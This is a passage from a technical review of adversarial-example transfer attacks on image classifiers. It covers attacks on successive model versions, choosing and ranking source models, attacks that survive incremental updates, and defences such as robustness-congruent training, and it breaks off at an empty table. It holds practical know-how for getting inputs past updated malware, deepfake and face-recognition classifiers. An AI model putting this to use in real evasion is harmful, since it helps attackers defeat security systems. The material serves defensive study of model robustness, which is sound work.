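The calculation also assumes that the next model is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. An owner who can guess what the attacker will send may instead look for a replacement that resists it. A 2017 Google Brain competition, described by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Teams submitted 91 programs for making adversarial images and 107 defended classifiers, and the attackers could neither inspect nor query the classifiers. The winning program used eight networks at once to make its images and fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. It succeeded only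 14% of the time against its hardest opponent, and none of the leading programs exceeded about 34% against its own hardest opponent. An attack's average success over many models can therefore be a poor forecast of its success against a successor chosen to resist it.

### A test on eight successive versions

Ding and colleagues compared two of the rules on an actual sequence of models. They used eight versions of one network, which the owner had built to share few weaknesses, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To attack each new version, the attacker ran PGD on all the earlier ones together, with a budget of 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

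The basic attacker made 1,000 inputs, each of which had fooled at least one earlier version, and submitted them all. The cautious attacker applied the strictest rule. The table shows the share of submitted inputs that fooled the new version when it ran without the input filter that Ding and colleagues tested as an extra defence.

| Version attacked | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
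| Fooled at least one earlier version | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
| Fooled every earlier version | 7% | 27% | 36% | 54% | 66% | 77% | 84% |

The two rules are identical for version 2, which has only one predecessor. After that, the cautious attacker does better, by only 1 point against versions 3 and 4 but by 9 points against version 8.

The gap is small because the strict rule had little to reject. Ding and colleagues found that over 90% of the basic attacker's inputs had already fooled every earlier version. If a filter discards a share $d$ of the inputs, it can raise a success rate $R$ to at most

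$$\frac{R}{1-d},$$

and it reaches this limit only if every discarded input would have failed. With $d$ at 10%, the limit is 57% for version 5, where the cautious attacker achieved 54%. For version 8 it is about 84%, which is what the cautious attacker achieved. If both rates come from the same batch of inputs, almost none of the inputs that the strict rule rejected at version 8 would have worked. The rule chose well but had few bad inputs to remove.

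Many inputs passed because the attack targeted all the earlier versions at once. An ordinary filter discards any input that doesn't fool all the old models. An attack on several models keeps adjusting each input until it fools them, which leaves fewer inputs for the filter to discard.

A nine-point difference can still matter to an attacker who fears discovery. Out of every 100 inputs submitted to version 8, the basic attacker has 25 failures and the cautious attacker has 16, a reduction of more than a third. But 16 failures would still give a watchful owner plenty of chances to notice the attack.

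The sequence was also unusually hard to attack. When Ding and colleagues built the versions with Shan and colleagues' earlier method, the basic attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time from the third version onwards, so a selection rule could have added less than 10 percentage points.

### Why success rises from version to version

Most of the rise in the bottom row of the table must have a cause other than the one in the Beta illustration, where each further success raises the expected chance that an input will work again. The top row rises almost as steeply, from 7% to 75%, although its rule never requires more than one earlier success.

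The attacker also gains source models along the sequence, from one when attacking version 2 to seven when attacking version 8. Ding and colleagues trained 50 candidate replacements and, at each replacement, deployed the one that the current attack fooled least often, so later versions come from a pool that has already lost its most resistant members.

Attacks built on just one earlier version help separate these causes. Within the same sequence they succeeded 19% of the time on average, and Ding and colleagues saw no clear upward trend among the later versions. If the later versions were simply weaker, these attacks should have succeeded more often over time too. The attacker's growing collection of source models therefore looks like the larger cause. The experiment can't settle the matter, because the pool shrank as the collection grew. A cleaner test would attack one fixed version using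 one old model, then two, then three.

### How much each extra source model adds

Research outside model versioning has come close to that test, with fixed targets and varying numbers of source models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built attacks on between 1 and 64 public image classifiers and tried them on seven others. Each attack had to make the target give one chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, with a budget of 8/255. The success rate, counted over all the images they crafted, roughly followed

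$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of source models and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the target and the setting. Under this rule every doubling of $T$ adds the same amount. If one source model gave 10% and two gave 16%, then four would give 22% and 64 would give 46%. The step from 1 model to 2 is worth as much as the step from 32 to 64.

The rule can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%. When Liu and colleagues let the attack cause any error, they had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep the rate from reaching its ceiling too early. They argue theoretically that an attack on $T$ models approaches the ideal attack as $T$ grows, but for this argument to apply, the models must be independent draws from one population. They acknowledge that public classifiers trained on the same photographs don't meet this condition, and successive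 versions of one product would be even further from meeting it.

When Liu and colleagues used only a few source models, the success rate varied widely depending on which ones they picked. Someone attacking successive models usually has few source models too, because they have to work with whichever versions have leaked.

How much more models help also depends on how the attack combines them. Each source model's gradient points in a somewhat different direction, so a plain average over many ordinary models can nearly cancel out. Liu and colleagues found that a simple attack of this kind still improved with more models, but less than methods designed to reduce the conflict between gradients. With such a method, a large set of ordinary source models also raised success against defended targets, by more than 20 points against adversarially trained models and by more than 70 against one that cleaned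 images before classifying them.

The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because an attack normally calculates a gradient for every source model at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this computation by drawing a few models at random for each step. They crafted 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and tried them on eight targets, four of them defended. A standard attack that used the same four source models at every step succeeded with 72.6% of the images. Using 20 models at every step raised this to 93.2% but took five times as much computation. Drawing four of the 20 at random for each step gave 88.4% with the same amount of computation as the standard attack.

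In a smaller comparison, three fixed models gave an average success rate of 30.8% against the defended targets. Using three models per step from a set of four raised it to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. This suggests that this works because of including the fourth model at some point, and that using all four at every step matters little.

Yang and colleagues then enlarged the set from 4 models to 40, still using four per step. Success rose quickly up to about 20 models and more slowly after that. They describe the slowdown as saturation, but it also fits the logarithmic rule, under which each doubling adds the same gain. Going from 4 models to 20 is 2.3 doublings, while going from 20 to 40 is only one, so under that rule the second increase should bring less than half the gain of the first.

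Few attackers will have 20 versions of one product. Going from one leaked version to seven, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, is 2.8 doublings and lies on the steep part of the curve. But successive versions often share a design, and attacks built from similar models were slightly less successful in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Four models from a single design family gave average success rates between 65.6% and 76.5%, depending on the family, compared with 78.5% for four models from different families. Most of the targets in those tests belonged to none of the families, whereas a product's next version closely resembles the earlier ones. That resemblance may more than make up for the lack of variety among the earlier versions.

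## Can an attacker tell in advance whether a particular input will work?

The cautious attacker's 84% success rate against the last of the eight versions is an average over many inputs, which is little help to someone who can send only one. Katzir and Elovici had such people in mind when they dismissed transfer attacks. Their examples are a traveller facing an airport's face-recognition camera and a state-sponsored spy whose operation takes months or years to prepare. The spy's employers want to reuse their tools and to stay anonymous even if someone discovers the attack, so they will probably drop any method that could expose them.

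Attackers who fear failure need to know whether a particular input will transfer, and Katzir and Elovici argue that they can't find out. Transfer depends on exactly where the target's decision boundary lies near that input, which is partly determined by random starting values that an attacker wouldn't know even with the target's design and data. Katzir and Elovici conclude that prediction is "practically impossible" without the target's parameters, and that the threat from these attackers can probably be ignored.

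The argument shows that chance affects the boundary, but not how much. If chance moved each boundary only slightly, an input well past the source model's boundary would still fool almost any target.

### Four experiments

To measure the effect of chance, Katzir and Elovici trained a source network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked 1,000 test images and made 100 adversarial examples from each. Then they trained 100 target networks with the same design and data but different random starting values, and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. This share is the example's expected transfer rate, the $p$ of the earlier calculations.

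The average transfer rate was only 8%, or 2% if the target model had to give the same wrong label as the source model (targeted transfer). The untargeted rate had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among the 100 examples made from one image, compared with 0.18 over the whole set. A few images transferred well whatever the perturbation, and most hardly transferred at all.

A second experiment used a larger network, VGG-19, and 100 photographs from CIFAR-10. The average rate rose to 36%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall.

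Katzir and Elovici reported the most discouraging result for attackers. They trained two source networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random start, ran the same attack with the same settings on both, and checked whether the two resulting inputs had the same outcome against each target. The outcomes matched in 82% of targeted and 80% of untargeted cases, but mostly because neither input fooled anything. When they removed inputs that fooled no target, agreement fell to 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

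They also tried the digit examples on 100 random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The average rate was 74%, but an example's rate on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with its rate on the neural networks. Testing an example on one type of model therefore gives an attacker little information about how it will do on another type.

### How unpredictable was it?

The digit results seem to conflict with the conclusion Katzir and Elovici draw from them. If nearly all perturbations of one image have the same transfer rate, but the rate varies widely between images, an attacker can gain a lot by choosing the right image.

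The published figures even allow a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose the attacker first tries every input on one spare model, trained like the targets, and keeps those that fool it. By the selection formula given earlier, the success rate on another target is the average rate plus the variance divided by the average. For the digits this is

$$0.08 + \frac{0.18^2}{0.08} \approx 0.49,$$

so a single rehearsal would raise the success rate from 8% to almost half. For the CIFAR-10 photographs it would go from 36% to about 92%.

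The CIFAR-10 figure is so high because the overall standard deviation, 0.45, is close to 0.48, the largest possible for rates that average 36%. Most inputs must have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. Katzir and Elovici report that perfect transfer was extremely rare, which is consistent with this because an input that fools 97 of 100 targets does not transfer perfectly.

The low agreement between the two source networks is also weaker evidence than it looks. It compares two different inputs, one built on each source, but an attacker would want to know whether the same input works on several models. The filter must also have removed about 73 of every 100 cases for untargeted agreement to fall from 80% to 27%. The removed cases were shared failures, and predicting a failure is useful to an attacker who can decide not to send the input.

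The choice of attack also made prediction harder. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which moves along the source's decision boundary and produces inputs very close to it. Suppose the target's boundary is, on average, in the same place as the source's, but shifts at random by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$. An input that has only just crossed the source's boundary then has a 50% chance of transferring, while one that lies $2s$ beyond it has a 98% chance. The measured averages of 8% and 36% were below half, perhaps because the attack tends to find places where the source's boundary is unusually near. Pushing inputs further past the boundary should make transfer more certain, but it would also make the changes easier to notice.

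### Ranking inputs before sending them

The most direct reply came from Levy and colleagues, a group that includes Elovici. They accept that no attacker can be certain, and ask instead which inputs are the best bets. To break the ties that arise when the attacker has only a few models for testing, they score each input by how much confidence those models have left in the correct label:

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - q_j(x')\big).$$

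Here $m$ is the number of test models and $q_j(x')$ is the probability that model $j$ gives to the correct label. Suppose two inputs both fool three test models. If the models give the correct label probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20% on the first input, that input scores 0.70. If the probabilities are 10%, 5% and 0% on the second, it scores 0.95 and ranks higher.

Levy and colleagues tried this on four image datasets, using three test models and a target that differed in design from every model the attacker held. The table shows the results for PGD with a DenseNet as the source and a Swin transformer as the target. The rates count only images that the target labelled correctly before the attack.

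| Images | No ranking | Best 20% | Best 10% | Best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20% | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18% | 54% | 66% | 77% |
| Chest X-rays | 29% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Road signs | 3% | 17% | 33% | 60% |

The road-sign figures are low because only 3.3% of the inputs worked. Even with a perfect ranking, just 67% of the top 5% would have worked.

The attacker needs several models for this. Levy and colleagues also tried ranking images by how unsure the source model alone was about the unaltered version. That helped in only 45 of 100 combinations, and then only for the top-ranked image. Ozbulak and colleagues had found a correlation of about 0.6 between this kind of uncertainty and the number of times an image transferred under PGD. That accounts for roughly a third of the variation, enough to improve a large batch but not to pick one input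 with confidence.

When Levy and colleagues fixed the image and ranked 27 perturbations of it, the gains were smaller, as the digit experiment would suggest, since perturbations of the same image transferred at nearly the same rate there. This limits the traveller, who can't choose another face. But the traveller can still learn from the test models that the disguise is unlikely to work, and decide not to travel.

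None of this meets Katzir and Elovici's standard of certainty, since even the best 5% of ImageNet inputs failed about one time in twenty. But few attacks offer certainty, so a fairer test is whether a ranked input is safer than the attacker's other options.

### Choosing the source model

An attacker who holds several models must also decide which one to use to craft the attack. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, studied this choice with 48 ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. They consider the success rate alone misleading because fooling a robust source model requires large changes to the image, which will fool most weaker targets whether or not the changes are in a good direction.

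They therefore keep only the direction of the change and measure how far the attacker must go along it before the target's label flips. Let $d_T$ be the average distance for the transfer attack, $d_W$ the distance for a white-box attack on the target, and $d_Q$ the distance for a query attack that sends the target 2,000 trial inputs. Their score is

$$T = \frac{d_Q - d_T}{d_Q - d_W}.$$

A transfer attack scores 1 if it needs no more change to the input than the white-box attack, and 0 if it needs as much as the query attack. If the distances are 1 for the white-box attack, 11 for the query attack and 6 for the transfer attack, the score is (11 − 6)/(11 − 1), or 0.5. A negative score means the attacker would have done better with the query attack.

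Their selection method, FiT, multiplies two estimates. The first compares the target's labels for 200 ordinary photographs, which the attacker sends to it, with those of each candidate source. The second measures how little change an adversarial example from each source needs to fool the attacker's other models. The table gives the scores for an attack called DI, which randomly transforms the image as it works.

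| How the attacker chooses | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Tests on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT, which combines the two | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from tests on the attacker's own models, which require no contact with the target. Choosing by similarity alone works less well, partly because it gives the same source for every image. Even the source that did best overall was not the best choice for about 40% of the images.

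Choosing source models well can also matter more than using many of them. Against one target, three sources chosen by FiT scored 0.56, while 20 chosen at random scored 0.47.

These scores overstate the attacker's chances in one respect, because they are calculated as if the attacker knew exactly how far to go in the chosen direction. Finding this out takes a few trial inputs, some of which will fail, and the traveller doesn't have those attempts. On the other hand, Maho and colleagues excluded sources with a design similar to the target's. Someone who attacks a succession of models usually has such sources, and inputs made with them often transfer better.

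### What makes a good source?

Several researchers have looked for a property that identifies a good source model without trials. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that similarity of design between source and target was an unreliable guide, and suggested comparing the perturbations that attacks produce on the two models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to white-box attacks, and found no consistent link between a model's rank and how well attacks built on it transferred.

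Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how similarly networks respond internally to the same images. A decision tree could use this similarity to predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for the Carlini–Wagner attack and all the black-box attacks they tried, though results varied across subsets of the data. The method predicts an average rate for a pair of networks, so it doesn't help an attacker choose between two inputs.

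Knowing which model the target was built from looks more useful. Many developers build a classifier by taking a pretrained backbone, which is a public network already trained on a large general dataset, and adapting it to a particular task. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that attacks built using only the backbone succeeded almost as often against the adapted model as white-box attacks did. A new version that keeps its predecessor's backbone may therefore keep this weakness.

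*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, from September 2026, is the most systematic recent test of source choice. It tests 60 detectors that combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The attacks, with a budget of 8/255, were meant to make 2,000 manipulated images pass as authentic. They almost always fooled the source detector. But AutoAttack (a standard battery of attacks) fooled the target only 7.2% of the time, averaged over all the other detectors as sources, and a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack 19.5%.

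With other traits equal, attacking from a model with the target's exact network raised AutoAttack's success by 22 percentage points. For the Carlini–Wagner variant, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. An attacker who holds the previous version of a product will often have a model that shares all three traits with the target. Because the study trained each detector configuration only once, it's unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

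The study also calculated how often at least one available attack would fool the target. The figure was 64.5%, even after excluding sources that shared the target's network or contained its full set of manipulated training images. This is an upper limit, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which attack to use. It also counts many attempts per image. For a detector trained on one type of manipulation, the restricted pool offers 30 sources and two attacks, or 60 tries. If each try had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. A working input therefore usually exists, but the 64.5% doesn't measure how often an attacker could pick it out at the first attempt.

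Defenders have a related problem, because they can't test a model against every source an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, therefore propose testing each model before release with attacks from at least one very similar and one very different source, and preferably from five or more sources. They report no experiments, and the similarity thresholds they suggest come from the work by Klause and Bunzel, whose predictions were unstable. An owner who is replacing a model can start more easily, because the old versions are obvious sources to test and the owner already has them.

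## Do attacks survive when a model is updated step by step?

In class-incremental learning, a single classifier is trained in stages, each of which adds new classes. A photo app might start with ten kinds of animal and add ten kinds of vehicle a month later. Often the owner no longer has all the old training images, or retraining on all of them is impractical. Training on the new classes then tends to overwrite what the model learned about the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Two common remedies are replay, which mixes a small store of old images into each new stage, and distillation, which penalises the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's.

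Both remedies keep the new model much closer to the old one than retraining from a new random start would. This helps accuracy but may also preserve weaknesses. *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reported that attackers could make models trained with eight such methods assign images to any class the attackers chose. Those attackers had access to the current model, though, while someone attacking a series of updated models has only an earlier version.

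### Attacks from an earlier stage

Kim and Lee tested this directly. Their attacker takes the model from stage $a$, builds an adversarial example $x'_a$ on it, and tries it on the model $f_T$ from the final stage $T$. The success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{a \to T} = \frac{\text{number with } f_T(x) = y \text{ and } f_T(x'_a) \neq y}{\text{number with } f_T(x) = y},$$

where both counts cover only test images from classes that the model had learned by stage $a$. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the first ten classes have 1,000 test images. Suppose the final model still labels 400 of them correctly, and the altered versions of 280 of those fool it. The rate is then 280/400, or 0.70. The other 600 images don't count, because the model had already forgotten them. An input doesn't need to have fooled the source model to count.

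Kim and Lee compared four learning methods, iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML, on two benchmarks. All four methods keep some old images for later training. Split-MNIST adds two classes of handwritten digit at each of five stages, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Split-CIFAR100 adds ten classes at each of ten stages, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives results on Split-CIFAR100 for the one-step gradient-sign attack and for AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and returns the first input that fools the source model.

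| Learning method | Attack | Built at stage 1 | Built at stage 5 | Built at stage 9 | Direct attack on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | One-step | 0.697 | 0.773 | 0.822 | 0.836 |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| GDumb | One-step | 0.701 | 0.708 | 0.972 | 0.802 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 0.110 | 0.533 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
| ER-ACE | One-step | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
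| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 0.443 | 0.363 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
| ER-AML | One-step | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 0.273 | 0.327 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

With iCaRL, inputs made by a one-step attack on the first-stage model still worked 69.7% of the time after nine updates, compared with 83.6% for a direct attack. These figures are listed under iCaRL in the paper's results table but attributed to GDumb in its text. PGD gave similar results to the one-step attack. AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack on the final model, but its success rate fell much more when its inputs were transferred. A likely reason is that it stops once it has fooled the source model, which can leave the input only just past that model's decision boundary.

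Kim and Lee conclude that attacks from later stages transfer better. The iCaRL rows for the one-step attack fit this, but with ER-ACE, attacks from the first stage did better than a direct attack on the final model. This may be because the test images also change between stages. The stage-1 column covers only the ten oldest classes, while the last column covers all 100, so the columns differ in the age of the classes as well as the age of the source model. Testing every source model on images from the first ten classes would separate the two effects.

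Some of the failures may also have little to do with the source model's gradient. Noise alone changed the predictions for many of the images that Ozbulak and colleagues tested, and a model that has to tell 100 classes apart after partly forgetting many of them could be at least as fragile. Testing the final model with random noise of the same size would show how much of the 0.70 comes from the attack.

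Results on Split-MNIST varied much more. With iCaRL, first-stage inputs succeeded at a rate of 0.774, against 0.953 for a direct attack. With the other three methods, every rate stayed below 0.2, even for direct attacks. That is strangely low for undefended networks and such a large budget, since Goodfellow and colleagues had defeated a simple digit classifier with a slightly smaller budget. Kim and Lee offer no explanation. These low figures are little evidence of whether attacks survive updates, because the attacks hardly worked even when direct. Dividing by the direct-attack rate gives a fairer measure, by which one-step inputs from the first stage kept 81% of their effect with iCaRL, 58% with GDumb, 56% with ER-ACE and 14% with ER-AML.

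### Similar models, steeper slopes

Kim and Lee propose two causes for the transfer between stages. One is that the stages resemble each other. On Split-MNIST, they compared each earlier model with the final one by the angle between their parameters and by how the two models represent the same images internally. The later the stage, the more similar its model was to the final one and the better attacks transferred. But similarity and transfer could both rise with the stage number without one causing the other, and five stages provide very few data points for checking this.

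Kim and Lee built PGD inputs on the stage-4 model and tried them on the stage-5 model, then did the reverse. The attacks worked better in one direction, which similarity also can't explain.

| Direction on Split-MNIST | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built at stage 4, tried at stage 5 | 0.941 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Built at stage 5, tried at stage 4 | 0.843 | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.094 |

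Their second cause is that the model becomes easier to attack as it learns more classes. They measured the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, averaged over many images. This length and a measure of the loss's curvature both grew from stage to stage. The model has to fit more boundaries into the same space, so a small change to an image changes the loss more.

The two causes correspond to the two factors in the formula of Demontis and colleagues. Similar stages have a small angle $\theta$ between their gradients, and a later stage has a longer gradient. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.8, and the gradient has length 1 at stage 4 and 1.25 at stage 5, an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the loss by 0.10 when it is made on stage 4 and used against stage 5, and by 0.08 when it is made on stage 5 and used against stage 4.

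The experiment doesn't rule out another possible explanation for the asymmetry. The stage-5 model may misclassify an input built on it as one of the two digits it learned last. The stage-4 model can't output those labels, so it may still classify the input correctly.

Research on adversarial training independently supports the second cause. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked each stage with PGD and measured accuracy under attack just after the model learned a group of classes and again at the end. With ordinary adversarial training on Split-CIFAR100 and a store of 2,000 old images, this accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points between the two measurements. Much of the drop was plain forgetting, since the final model labelled only 19% of clean images correctly. But the loss surface, which adversarial training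 normally flattens, also changed as new classes were added.

Cho and colleagues trace part of the problem to a conflict in training. An adversarial image of a new class often raises the model's score for an old class. Training then pushes the old class's score down, which damages what the model had learned about that class. Their method, FLAIR, trains the scores of the new classes separately. It also trains the new model to match the change in the old model's outputs between a clean image and its altered version, because that change reflects the slope and curvature of the old model's output function. FLAIR cut the loss of accuracy under attack from 29 points to 8, but the final model withstood PGD on only 17% of test images.

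Kim and Lee tried their stage-transferred attacks on three such defences, including two versions of FLAIR. Success rates fell, but one-step inputs from stage 9 still succeeded nearly half the time. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that adding adversarial training directly to methods that store old images sped up forgetting and brought only limited robustness.

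### Attacks that aim at one label

In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite observation, that existing attacks often fail after updates. They studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-100, the success rate of a recent targeted attack stayed above 20% for no more than 30 added classes.

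The proposed explanation is that each update shifts the regions belonging to the old classes. A perturbation that used to move an image into the "road" region may now move it into a different region or leave its class unchanged. An attack that uses only the first model's gradient targets the "road" region as it was in that model.

Their method, SAE, therefore aims at something more stable. It uses CLIP, a public model that places images and written words in a common space, so that a picture of a road lies near the word "road". The attacker looks for a single pattern of pixel changes that will turn any image into the target class. For each training image, SAE measures how the pattern moves the image in CLIP's space. It compares this movement with the direction from the image's own class name to the target's name, which gives a similarity $s_{\text{pos}}$, and with the direction to the average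 of the other class names, which gives $s_{\text{neg}}$. The loss to reduce is

$$-\log \frac{s_{\text{pos}}}{s_{\text{pos}} + s_{\text{neg}}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.3, and falls to 0.29 if the pattern moves images more clearly towards "road", with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. A second term makes sure the pattern also works on the first model, the only version the attacker has. SAE also drops training images that already contain something like the target, such as a bicycle photographed on a road, and randomly rotates, scales and shifts the rest.

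The attacker doesn't need the owner's training data but must know the names of all the classes, including those the model will learn later. Liu and colleagues tested SAE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 with nine learning methods and a perturbation budget of 32/255. The models learned ten classes in each of ten stages, and the score is the attack's success rate averaged over the models from all ten stages.

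| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| UnivIntruder, which also uses CLIP | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| MI-FGSM, an iterated gradient attack | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| AIM, which uses an image generator | 19.3% | 2.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 31.28 percentage points is SAE's lead over the average of six rival attacks, several of which scored close to zero. Its lead over the best rival was about 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100. The score also includes the first model, which the attacker used to build the pattern. An attack that always fooled that model and never fooled a later one would still score 10%. Excluding the first model, SAE averaged 35.45%.

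CLIP accounts for most of the improvement. Using only the first model's gradients gave 21.6% on CIFAR-100, adding the CLIP term raised this to 42.8%, and filtering and altering the training images raised it to 50.1%. Results also depended heavily on the target. Across five learning methods, SAE averaged 87% when the target was "bicycle" but 18% when it was "cloud".

SAE did worst, at 9.4% on CIFAR-100, against a model updated with no protection against forgetting. Liu and colleagues suspect forgetting is the reason, because an attacker can hardly steer a model towards a class it no longer recognises. Targeted attacks may therefore keep working for longer against learning methods that preserve old classes better. But the link is loose, since SAE did best, at 85.3%, against a method called PodNet, whose accuracy on clean images was below average.

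### Why the two results differ

The choice of data can't explain much of the disagreement, because both teams used CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes. Both also tested iCaRL. Kim and Lee's iterated attack from the first stage reached 70% against the final iCaRL model. Liu and colleagues' iterated attack averaged 18% with iCaRL, even though that average includes the first model.

The difference in budgets doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues' attack was weaker, since they allowed changes four times as large. A smaller budget would have weakened it further. With "skyscraper" as the target, halving the budget to 16/255 cut SAE's score from 77% to 54%.

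The results probably differ because the studies assume different goals for the attacker. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a rabbit so that the first model labels it "train", and after several updates the model labels it "bus". Kim and Lee would count this as a success because the label is still wrong, but Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure because the label is no longer "train". Katzir and Elovici found a similar gap between these two measures in their digit experiment. Liu and colleagues say they left out untargeted attacks because a large enough perturbation misleads updated models anyway, which agrees with Kim and Lee's finding.

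Other differences could contribute. SAE uses one pattern that must work on every image, while Kim and Lee's attacker tailors the change to each image, and the two teams used different networks. Counting how many of Kim and Lee's inputs still get their original wrong label at the final stage would show how much the goal matters.

An attacker who wants to get a banned image past a filter can use any harmless label, so the higher success rates apply. Someone who wants a camera to recognise them as a particular employee needs a targeted attack. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) applies this stricter standard to classifiers that developers build on public pretrained networks. The attack succeeds only if it produces the chosen label even after the developer has fine-tuned the network.

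### Updates that reopen old weaknesses

An update can also create openings for an attacker where the old model had none. Even a better model may get some inputs wrong that its predecessor got right. Researchers call such a reversal a negative flip, and its rate over $n$ test inputs is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number with } f_{\text{old}}(x) = y \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x) \neq y}{n}.$$

Average accuracy hides these reversals because it combines them with the errors that the update corrects. Suppose an old malware detector catches 840 of 1,000 malicious files. The new version catches 44 files that the old one missed but misses 34 that the old one caught. Detection rises from 84% to 85%, yet 34 known threats can now get through. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their old files and trying them again, unaltered, after each update.

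*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two collections of Android apps, updating the detectors for every three months of data. On the first collection, most neural-network detectors had average reversal rates of about 1.5% to 4% of malware per update, and linear detectors reached 6.4%. Training a neural network on all the old data as well as the new at each update lowered its rate to 1.2%, but this soon becomes impractical for a company that receives hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

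Reversals are especially common when an update adds classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes this to shrinking margins, where the margin is the correct class's lead in score over the other classes. An update that shifts the scores by 1 point can change an image's label if the correct class leads by 0.5, but not if it leads by 2. Ghiani and colleagues found reversal rates of up to 19% when a detector learned 100 malware families, ten at a time.

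They reduced reversals with positive-congruent training (PCT), an existing method that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on inputs the old model got right. For one neural-network detector on the first collection, the reversal rate fell from 3.4% to 1.2%. But the penalty can do more harm than good. On the second collection, it cut that detector's reversals from 2.9% to 1.8% but lowered the share of malware it caught from 85% to 81%.

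### Robustness-congruent training

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea from ordinary inputs to attacks. They count a robustness negative flip when their attack, within the budget, finds no adversarial example for an image on the old model but finds one on the new model. They compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attacks of up to 8/255. Replacing one classifier with a more robust one still exposed between 2.5% and 6.3% of test images that the old model had protected.

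In one such replacement, the share of images that the attack could turn into errors fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of images had become vulnerable and 7.2% had become safe. A cautious attacker who had discarded every input that an old version resisted would miss the newly vulnerable images. However, these rates don't measure how often a discarded input would work unchanged on the new model, because Angioni and colleagues built a fresh attack on each model with full access to it.

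Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the improved model $f_{\text{src}}$ that the owner wants to deploy and fine-tunes it into a new model $f$. For each training image $x_i$, an attack looks for the altered version $x'_i$ that makes the following loss largest, and training then adjusts $f$ to reduce it:

$$\gamma L(y_i, f(x'_i)) + \alpha D\big(f(x'_i), f_{\text{src}}(x'_i)\big) + \beta \, \mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}(x'_i) \, D\big(f(x'_i), f_{\text{old}}(x'_i)\big).$$

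The term with $\gamma$ is ordinary adversarial training, which rewards the correct label on the altered image. The term with $\alpha$ keeps $f$ close to the improved model, with $D$ defined as half the squared distance between two models' outputs. The last term penalises reversals. Its factor $\mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}(x'_i)$ is 1 if the old model labelled the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the term keeps $f$ close to the old model only on images the old model got right. The three weights add up to 1.

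Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with plain replacement, PCT, and a version of PCT that uses adversarial images. The table shows averages for ten CIFAR-10 updates and four ImageNet updates. The CIFAR-10 updates are those with the most robustness flips among the updates where the new model was both more accurate and more robust.

| Update method | Clean images newly wrong, CIFAR-10 | Images newly open to attack, CIFAR-10 | Images newly open to attack, ImageNet |
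|---|---|---|---|
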